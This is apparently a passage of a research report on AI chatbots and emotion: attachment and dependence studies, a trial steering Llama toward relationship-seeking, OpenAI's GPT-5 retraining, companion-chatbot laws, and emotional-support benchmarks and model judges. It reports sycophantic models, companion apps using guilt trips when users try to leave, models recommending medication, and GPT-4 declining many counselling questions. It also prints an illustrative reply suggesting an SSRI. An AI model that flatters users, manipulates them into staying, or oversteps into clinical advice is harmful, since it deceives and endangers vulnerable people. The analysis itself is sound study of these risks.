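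Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in emotion vectors such as "desperate" while a model is in use. But in Hollowell's replication, at least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content, although the surrounding passages were usually emotional. An alarm based on whole passages would probably be more reliable than one triggered by a single token.

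## Comfort, dependence and attachment in users

People can become attached to a chatbot that writes affectionately, whatever is happening inside it. This also happens outside companion apps such as Replika. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of this group had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

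### Four terms and a lonely user

Suppose a woman who lives alone starts talking to a chatbot most evenings. After three months she feels less lonely, but she sees her friends once a fortnight instead of once a week. At least four terms might apply to her:

| Term | Meaning | What it would take in her case |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Feeling better during or after a conversation | She already feels better |
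| Attachment | A lasting bond with someone or something a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, draws confidence from and misses when apart | She would go to the chatbot first when upset, miss it during an outage, and feel more able to face other things because of it |
| Emotional reliance | Depending on a model for emotional needs at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing | The conversations would have to be a reason she sees her friends less |
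| Addiction | Use that a person cannot control and continues despite serious harm | She would try to cut down and fail, or carry on while it damaged her life |

So far, only comfort clearly applies. The chatbot may have replaced some of the user's evenings with friends, or her friends may have become busier and she turned to the chatbot as a result. It would help to know what she does when a friend invites her out on an evening she would normally spend chatting.

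The number of hours she spends on it would not be enough to show whether there is reason to worry about her. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use can be using AI for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing distress. Some questionnaires are designed to separate these. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the AI Attachment Scale, which scores emotional closeness separately from social substitution, meaning the use of AI in place of human contact. If the woman scored high on closeness and low on substitution, there would be less reason to worry about her.

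Researchers often use the terms "dependence" and "attachment" loosely. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues compared 12 studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions. They concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. These figures do not show whether the students' friendships were suffering.

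The review does not rule out attachment or addiction. It is not exhaustive, the records of its original search no longer exist, and two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed. Some users describe a loss of control. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research suggesting that some people develop addictive patterns of use that affect their daily lives, and that chatbot design may be partly to blame. It also notes that AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis.

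### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of the same task. The versions combined three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal). Random assignment let the researchers test whether the version people used affected their loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI.

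The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between these conditions. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the conditions, although the conversations differed. Each voice or text condition had only about 330 people, so the trial could have missed small effects. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

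The participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted it more, or found it more socially attractive, also tended to be more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and loneliness may lead people to chat more. If the woman's friends go away for a month, she might feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot every night, and a chart of her use and loneliness would look the same as if the chatbot had made her lonelier.

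### Two weeks without AI

A later experiment dealt with this by assigning people to stop using AI assistants. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint in which Dora Zhao of Stanford and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid 306 of them to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

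Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference persisted two weeks after people went back to using AI. That group also had more in-person contact with others. Because people were randomly assigned to stop for longer, this is reasonable evidence that regular use can displace some human contact. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers designed the study to detect a difference of 0.30, their main analysis departed from their registered plan, and a fifth of participants did not finish the two-week phase. People paid to give up ChatGPT may also have made a point of seeing others.

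Most of the participants did not use ChatGPT for companionship. Productivity was the main use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some turned back to friends, relatives and coworkers for everyday help. If someone used to ring a friend to ask how to fix a tap, a chatbot could reduce contact between them without ever discussing feelings. Changing a model's emotional replies would not prevent this kind of displacement.

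### Training a model to seek closeness

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is much more relevant to emotional training data, because they trained the model's manner and then varied how strong that manner was. They wanted to compare replies meant to build a relationship with the user and replies meant to avoid one. Relationship-seeking replies might include jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, personal disclosures and signs of being invested in the user.

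Three language models generated 5,510 test cases, and a fourth graded them for coherence, relevance and realism. The researchers kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10 and turned them into more than 16,000 pairs, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. They then used the pairs to train a steering vector v for Llama-3.1-70B. The loss was similar to the DPO loss that Soligo and colleagues used to make Gemma's responses calmer, but training changed only v, not the model's weights. At each step, the researchers randomly either added v to the activations at one layer or subtracted it. Training adjusted v to favour the relationship-seeking reply when it was added and the relationship-avoiding reply when it was subtracted, so the same vector can steer the model in either direction.

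During the trial, the researchers added λv to the model's activations, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each participant. A positive λ made the model more relationship-seeking and a negative one made it more formal and distant. The 2,028 participants were asked to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations. Memory had little effect on most outcomes.

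The table gives the differences in points on scales from 0 to 100, averaged over the trial or measured at its end:

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
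| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

People felt closer to the relationship-seeking model, which was the purpose of its training data. But the topic affected reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could talk to the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. Someone who followed good advice about sleep would score higher, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a person relied on the AI at the expense of friends or work.

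#### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people would keep wanting something they had come to like less, as can happen with drugs or gambling. In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the others.

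Meanwhile, participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the month. It grew slightly faster with relationship-seeking models and was 6 points higher with them on average. Participants' sense of being understood declined over the same period. Of all participants, 23% became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the AI less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the topics were also emotional.

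"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. Sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people often feel a little sad when a daily activity ends. A behavioural measure also gave less support for dependency. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall.

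Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect over that period was probably very small. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. In a non-randomised comparison with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not, so the gap may reflect a lack of benefit from emotional conversations more than harm.

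These averages come from the general population and could hide a benefit or harm to very lonely people. They also do not contradict Therabot's results, which came from people with clinical symptoms using a chatbot designed for therapy.

#### What closeness was mixed with

The relationship-seeking models were also more sycophantic. Over a slightly wider steering range than the trial used, average sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. Some of the closeness participants felt, and some of the appeal that faded, may therefore have come from the models agreeing with them. Researchers could separate the effects of agreement and friendliness by training a second vector on pairs of replies that take the same position and differ only in friendliness, then repeating the trial with it.

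Attachment, engagement and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, λ = 0.5, and the most intense version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly near the level with the greatest effect.

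Preference training may help explain this trend. Raters usually judge a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking model has its greatest advantage. A developer who collected only first-session ratings would overestimate how much people will like such a model a month later. Asking the same people again after several weeks would correct some of that error, though it costs more and delays training. The follow-up would need to ask how much they like the model as well as whether they want to continue, because the desire to continue persisted as liking faded.

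Commercial products can also encourage use in ways that have little to do with comfort. Harvard D3 describes an audit of five major companion platforms that all used emotionally manipulative replies, such as guilt trips, when people tried to leave. A developer who selected longer conversations for training could end up rewarding these replies.

### OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5

OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to discourage emotional reliance and to respond better to psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. The company said it began by writing "taxonomies", detailed guides that describe each kind of sensitive conversation and good and bad replies to it. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of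 real relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the wider project. Some wrote ideal replies, and others analysed or rated the models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI used the guides to teach the model and to score it, so the scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply.

In one published example, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. The model thanks the user, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not replace them, and asks what makes the conversations feel easier. The reply is warm and does not criticise the user. But it also offers to be there at any time and ends with a question that keeps the conversation going, so it could encourage someone either to ring a friend or to carry on chatting.

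OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company acknowledges that estimates of something this rare are sensitive to false alarms. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users really are heavily attached. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 120 attached users and 100 others. The estimated rate would then be 0.22% instead of 0.15%.

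The company reports three improvements in how the model handles emotional reliance:

- In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of desired replies rose from 50% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97%.
- Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies than from GPT-4o.
- In recent real conversations, the estimated rate of replies that fell short was about 80% lower than before.

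The first two results are hard to reconcile. If the new model gave undesirable replies only 3% of the time in the clinicians' review, a 42% reduction would mean that GPT-4o gave them only about 5% of the time, which is unlikely on conversations chosen for their difficulty. The clinicians were probably stricter than the automated scorer, or they judged harder conversations.

Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. If each approved half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 74% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.48. A score of 97% is therefore better evidence that the model follows the written guide closely than that clinicians would approve of nearly all its replies.

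All of these figures come from OpenAI. The company did not report whether users came to rely on ChatGPT less or saw more of other people, the outcome the retraining was meant to improve. It says it will include emotional reliance in the standard safety tests for future models, which it had not done for the GPT-4o update.

### When an update changes the model's manner

Making a model less affectionate can upset people who are attached to it. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, from the 30 days before and after a major update to each. Replika's February 2023 update abruptly removed erotic roleplay. The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic.

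| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI can give people security and make them more resilient. He does not consider it a problem in itself, but he is concerned that it leaves people vulnerable to a company's decisions.

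The updates probably caused much of the rise in negative posts, given the timing. It is less clear how many people they hurt, or how badly. The figures are counts of posts rather than people, and someone who is upset may post more often. Mentioning depression on Reddit is not a diagnosis, and people who post on these forums are probably more devoted than the average user. Both updates also changed more than the model's tone. Replika's removed a feature that people had paid for, and GPT-5 was a new model in many respects.

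De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth or personality. That is sensible when the change has no other purpose, but a company should not leave a model sycophantic because people have grown fond of it. Sycophantic advice made people less willing to apologise, but they still liked it. A developer who has to make such a change could announce it in advance, make it gradually, and train the new version to talk about the loss if a user brings it up. OpenAI announced GPT-5 ahead of time, and users on ChatGPT's forum reacted less strongly than those on Replika's, but the products differ too much to conclude that the announcement was the reason.

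The upset also shows why it matters to get a model's manner right at first. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, before many people could have grown used to it, but a model that stays available for a year gives far more people time to become attached.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law sets no rules for training data. Other states are considering their own versions, and JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, covers two bills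 introduced there. China's rules on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to clean and diversify their training data, assess the safety of synthetic data, and get separate consent before training on users' conversations. It also barred them from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The rules in force may differ on these points.

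## Measuring emotional behaviour

Developers and regulators need tests to tell whether a model has become better at responding to feelings. A test can measure what the model knows about emotions, how good a single reply is, how the model behaves over a long conversation, or how talking to the model affects the person. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose the student who failed an exam writes, "I failed the resit too. I've hardly slept for two weeks and I can't tell my parents." The model replies:

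> That sounds so lonely, and I can see why you'd feel ashamed. Two weeks of bad sleep points to depression, so I suggest asking your doctor for an SSRI. You don't owe your parents an explanation, and I'm always here.

An SSRI is a common type of antidepressant. The four kinds of test would treat this reply very differently:

| What the test measures | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about emotions | Good. The model infers shame, which the student had not named. |
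| Quality of the reply | Mixed. It sounds empathetic, but it offers a diagnosis and a drug on the strength of one message. |
| Behaviour over a long conversation | Unknown. "I'm always here" would be a bad sign if it came up whenever the student mentioned other people. |
| Effect on the student | Unknown. The student may feel better tonight and still be hiding the result a month later. |

### Knowledge about emotions

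In *EQ-Bench*, Paech (2023) asked models 60 questions, each about how intensely a character in a dialogue would feel certain emotions. The scores were highly repeatable and correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation may be high because understanding emotions is part of general ability, or because the questions mostly test careful reading.

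Other knowledge tests use professional exams. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025), which is based on the US National Counselor Examination, reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already exceeded the level needed for a licence. A team that changes its emotional data should still run a test like this, because a lower score would show that the model had lost counselling knowledge. A high score, however, is poor evidence that the model replies well. On AttuneBench, which has models both assess conversations and draft replies, a Qwen model was the strongest at judging conversations as a whole, but its replies scored lowest, 9 points below those of the next-lowest model.

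### CounselBench and its clinicians

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, tested replies directly. They took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous questions, and collected four answers to each. Three came from models and one was the therapist's answer with the most upvotes. They recruited 100 mental health professionals, and five of them rated each answer without knowing who had written it or that any came from a model. The first two columns and the last use scales from 1 to 5, and lower toxicity is better:

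| Source of answer | Overall | Empathy | Gave medical advice | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 14% | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 7% | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 8% | 1.64 |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 2.72 | 17% | 2.56 |

"Medical advice" here means guidance that only a licensed professional should give, after assessing the person. The best-liked model gave it about twice as often as the other two. GPT-4 had a lower rate, but it declined to help in about a third of its answers and recommended a professional. The therapists' low scores are weak evidence about therapy, because their answers were informal forum posts.

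The professionals agreed well on the rating scales, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.83. That is far higher than the agreement on emotion labels, perhaps because the four answers to each question differed so much in quality.

Li and colleagues then looked for specific faults. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six kinds of failure, with 20 questions for each. Five others checked whether the replies contained the fault. The March 2026 version of the paper covers nine models, including these four:

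| Failure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends specific medication | 0% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Suggests a therapy technique | 20% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Speculates about symptoms | 45% | 60% | 45% | 37% |
| Is judgemental | 25% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Is apathetic | 20% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Makes unsupported assumptions | 35% | 15% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-5 was less judgemental than GPT-4 and made fewer assumptions, but it was much more likely to act as a clinician. An average over the six rows would hide this. With only about 20 questions per row, the true rate behind the 47% could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%, though that is still well above the other models here.

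It is debatable whether suggesting a therapy technique should count as a failure. The professionals objected that methods such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness need tailoring to the person. But ESConv includes suggestions as a normal part of support, so a model trained on it could lose marks on CounselBench for making them. *CARE-MH* (2026) addresses this mismatch by scoring replies to one benchmark's questions with another benchmark's criteria.

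### Simulated users over several turns

LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* describes the current version of the benchmark as a test of 45 role-play scenarios, most of them with prewritten messages over three turns. Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares pairs of models on eight criteria, including empathy, insight, and whether the model validates or challenges the user appropriately, and the benchmark converts the results into Elo ratings. LLM Stats ranks Grok-4.1 Thinking first with 1586, but lists only one other model, Grok-4.1, with 1585.

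Prewritten user messages don't change with the model's replies, so they can't show whether a bad reply makes the user withdraw. SAGE, the framework behind the Sentient Benchmark, instead uses simulated users like those used to train RLVER. The simulator uses its updated emotion score to write the user's next message, so a bad reply can change the rest of the conversation (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Sentient Agent as a Judge*).

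In the May 2025 paper, which used DeepSeek-V3 to simulate users, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first of 18 models with an average final score of 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. The newer version brought 51 of the 100 simulated users to the top of the scale and left 4 below 10, whereas the older one left 51 below 10. The small Qwen model trained with CARE has since scored above 90, so the benchmark may soon be too easy for models trained on simulated users.

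The evidence that SAGE measures support is weaker than it looks. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard inventory, but DeepSeek-V3 produced both the scores and the ratings. The model simulated the user's private thoughts, then rated how well they matched the inventory's statements. In a more independent check, four people read 100 dialogue contexts and agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time about whether the user's mood should rise or fall. But they were also told the user's hidden intention, so they were checking whether the simulator followed its script.

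Some of SAGE's simulated users, like those used to train RLVER, want to hear that they did nothing wrong (11 of the 100 scenarios) or to be praised (13), so a team using SAGE should report those scenarios separately.

*K-Bench* (2026) uses simulated patients to test how models handle high-risk mental health conversations. Its researchers compared the simulated patients' messages with 1,151 messages from 50 real conversations and judged the simulated ones realistic. A simulated patient can hint at suicide until the model asks about it, which a test using a single message can't reproduce.

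INTIMA, a companionship benchmark that Hugging Face researchers published in 2025, has 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours. It sorts replies into those that reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all the models the researchers tested, including Gemma 3 and Claude 4. A reinforcing reply isn't necessarily harmful, since warmth towards a lonely person could count as reinforcing. INTIMA is therefore better for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding whether either is safe.

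### Onlookers and the person being helped

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) is the best-known comparison of AI and human compassion. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In all four, they rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate and preferred them.

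Only 305 of the 556 participants compared GPT-4 with trained crisis responders. The others compared it with members of the public selected for writing compassionate replies. The responders were five volunteers from a Toronto helpline, trained for phone calls, where they can listen, ask questions and use their voice. In the experiment, they wrote one reply to a stranger's paragraph. The result is good evidence that readers find GPT-4's messages compassionate, but weak evidence that it would do better than a responder on a call.

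The raters were also onlookers, and the person being helped is in a different position in several ways:

- **They know whether the reply is right about them.** An onlooker may admire a guess about their feelings that is simply wrong.
- **They see more than one reply.** A template that looks thoughtful once can become tiresome by the tenth message.
- **They may care who is replying.** Anat Perry, who runs a social neuroscience lab at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told Psyche that people want to "feel felt", and to know that someone cared enough to make the effort.
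- **They have to live with the consequences.** An onlooker never finds out whether the student told their parents.

Studies give mixed results on how knowing who wrote a reply affects people's response to it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that people still preferred GPT-4's replies when the labels were visible. They also describe an earlier study in which participants received the replies themselves. AI replies made these participants feel more heard than human replies did, but participants felt less heard when they believed a machine had written the reply. With accurate labels, AI and human replies made them feel equally heard.

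*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, finds the same two effects more widely, and adds that people tend to prefer human empathy even when they rate the AI's words higher. *The AI Empathy Paradox* describes four experiments by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which people found ChatGPT's replies more empathetic but chose to hear from a human 57–62% of the time, a modest majority that the article calls a wide margin.

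Asking the person who received the reply is better than asking an onlooker, but one rating straight after the conversation is not enough. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) measured the effects of AI support immediately after minor everyday upsets, but acknowledge that they do not know how long these effects last. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, participants' moods were slightly better after each conversation, but there was no detectable gain in their emotional health.

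### How far to trust model judges

Most of these tests use a language model to score replies, because clinicians are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues had nine models rate the same answers that their professionals had rated. Most gave higher scores than the professionals, often with perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. All nine gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, even to answers that professionals had flagged. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) also found inflated scores when it compared four judges with human experts on 1,000 conversations.

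Inflated scores would not matter much if the judges still ranked models correctly. Li and colleagues say they do not, because every judge rated Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality while the professionals ranked Gemini last. But the professionals' average scores for the two models were nearly tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

The results on specific failures are more worrying. On the questions written to provoke faults, the best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.50. The highest accuracy was 74%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Professionals found the fault in about 26% of replies, averaged over all nine models and six kinds of failure, so a judge that always answered "no fault" would also have been about 74% accurate.

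Missed faults and false alarms can hide a real change. If a judge catches a share s of faulty replies and wrongly flags a share f of good ones, a true failure rate p produces an observed rate of

o = sp + f(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (o − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 60% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If new training data doubles the failure rate from 10% to 20%, the share of replies the judge flags rises only from 24% to 28%. A team can correct for this by having clinicians label a sample of replies to estimate both of the judge's rates. It needs a separate sample for each version of the model, because a warmer tone may make the judge miss more faults.

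#### Length, flattery and family resemblance

Studies disagree about how strongly judges favour long answers. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites one study in which GPT-4 agreed with people's chatbot preferences 85% of the time but favoured longer answers and answers in a particular position. It cites another that found no bias towards length. The safest course is to compare replies of similar length and show each pair in both orders.

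Effusive replies are a particular problem with emotional data. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o as SAGE's simulator, the average score rose from 46.5 to 64.8. In spot checks, GPT-4o rewarded reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave less credit to comfort that ignored the cause of the problem. Scores from different simulators are therefore not comparable, although the ranking of the models was fairly stable, with rank correlations of 0.84 or more.

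A judge might also favour a model trained on similar text, because the two share habits. The results of Fu and colleagues allow a rough check. GPT-4o rated its own replies 0.23 points higher for empathy than people did. It also rated replies from Qwen-Max, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 higher than people did, by 0.13, 0.22 and 0.36 points, an average of 0.24. GPT-4o's ratings were therefore too high, but on average by about the same amount for its own replies as for those of the other models.

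The risk is greater when the same model writes the training data and scores the results. GPT-4o wrote the replies in the smaller dataset that Shi and colleagues used, and it scored their models on CounselBench. Their warm examples came from a mental health collection that they trace partly to CounselChat, the source of CounselBench's questions, so the models may have seen similar questions in training. A score from one test is also not enough. In their ShareGPT experiment, warm rewriting raised the DeepSeek model's CounselBench score from 3.55 to 4.49, while its honesty score fell from 0.68 to 0.57.

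#### When judges match clinicians

Some judges do much better. *MindEval* (2025), another test with simulated patients, reports that judges can be on par with clinical psychologists. On *K-Bench*, the judge exactly matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 items, more often than clinicians agreed with one another.

That comparison makes the judge look better than the clinicians partly because it is easier to agree with a consensus than with another individual. Suppose each clinician is right about a yes-or-no item 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two of them will agree 82% of the time. The majority of three will be right 97% of the time, so a fourth clinician of the same ability would agree with it about 88% of the time. The 94.2% also comes from what the researchers call the calibration set, and new conversations would be a harder test.

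Even so, 94.2% is high, probably partly because of the type of question. *K-Bench* splits a conversation into many specific items, and "Did the model ask about suicide?" is easier to mark than "How empathetic was this?" Clinicians agreed most about whether a model recognised and responded to risk, and least about how severe the risk was. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also cites evidence that criteria written for each test item work better than general ones.

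### What outsiders can check

Developers publish some of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Scores for sycophancy or emotional reliance are hard to compare between companies if each chooses its own test conversations and its own definition of a good reply. OpenAI's 97% score for emotional reliance, for example, measures agreement with the company's own guide.

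Outsiders with access to a model can run public tests on it. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, made this easier by picking out the 610 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, and having clinicians check the selection. They released the conversations, models' responses, grades and code, so others can dispute individual grades. Outsiders can also look for expressed distress in any chatbot by rejecting its answers, as Soligo and colleagues did.

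Outside researchers can't recalculate a rate that a company estimated from private conversations, or check measurements of emotion vectors inside a model like Claude, whose weights are not public. Public test questions are less reliable if a developer has trained on them, which may happen. Li and colleagues suggest using CounselBench's ratings for training as well as testing, and a team that does so needs new questions for its tests.

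### A minimum set of tests

A team changing its emotional data should keep a private set of prompts and run it on three models: the current one, one trained on the new data, and one trained on the same conversations in their original wording. SocioT or a similar score can confirm that the tone has changed. The smallest set that would catch most of the failures described so far is:

1. **Questions with known answers**, asked plainly, with an emotional remark as in EMOFACT, and with a false belief.
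2. **Personal disputes**, half with the user at fault and half not, so that a model that agrees with everyone stands out from one that judges well.
3. **Single messages about distress**, from ordinary sadness to hinted and explicit crises. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote each reply should check for specific faults, such as a missed crisis or a recommended drug.
4. **Conversations of at least ten turns with simulated users**, using simulators from two model families. Some users should want validation, some should prefer the model to their friends, and some should reject every answer.
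5. **A trial with real users** before a wide release, with questions about their wellbeing and relationships, repeated after several weeks.

The tests need enough prompts to detect a change that matters. A team needs about 200 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs nearly 700 to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. The team should also decide beforehand which results would block a release. OpenAI had not done this for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.
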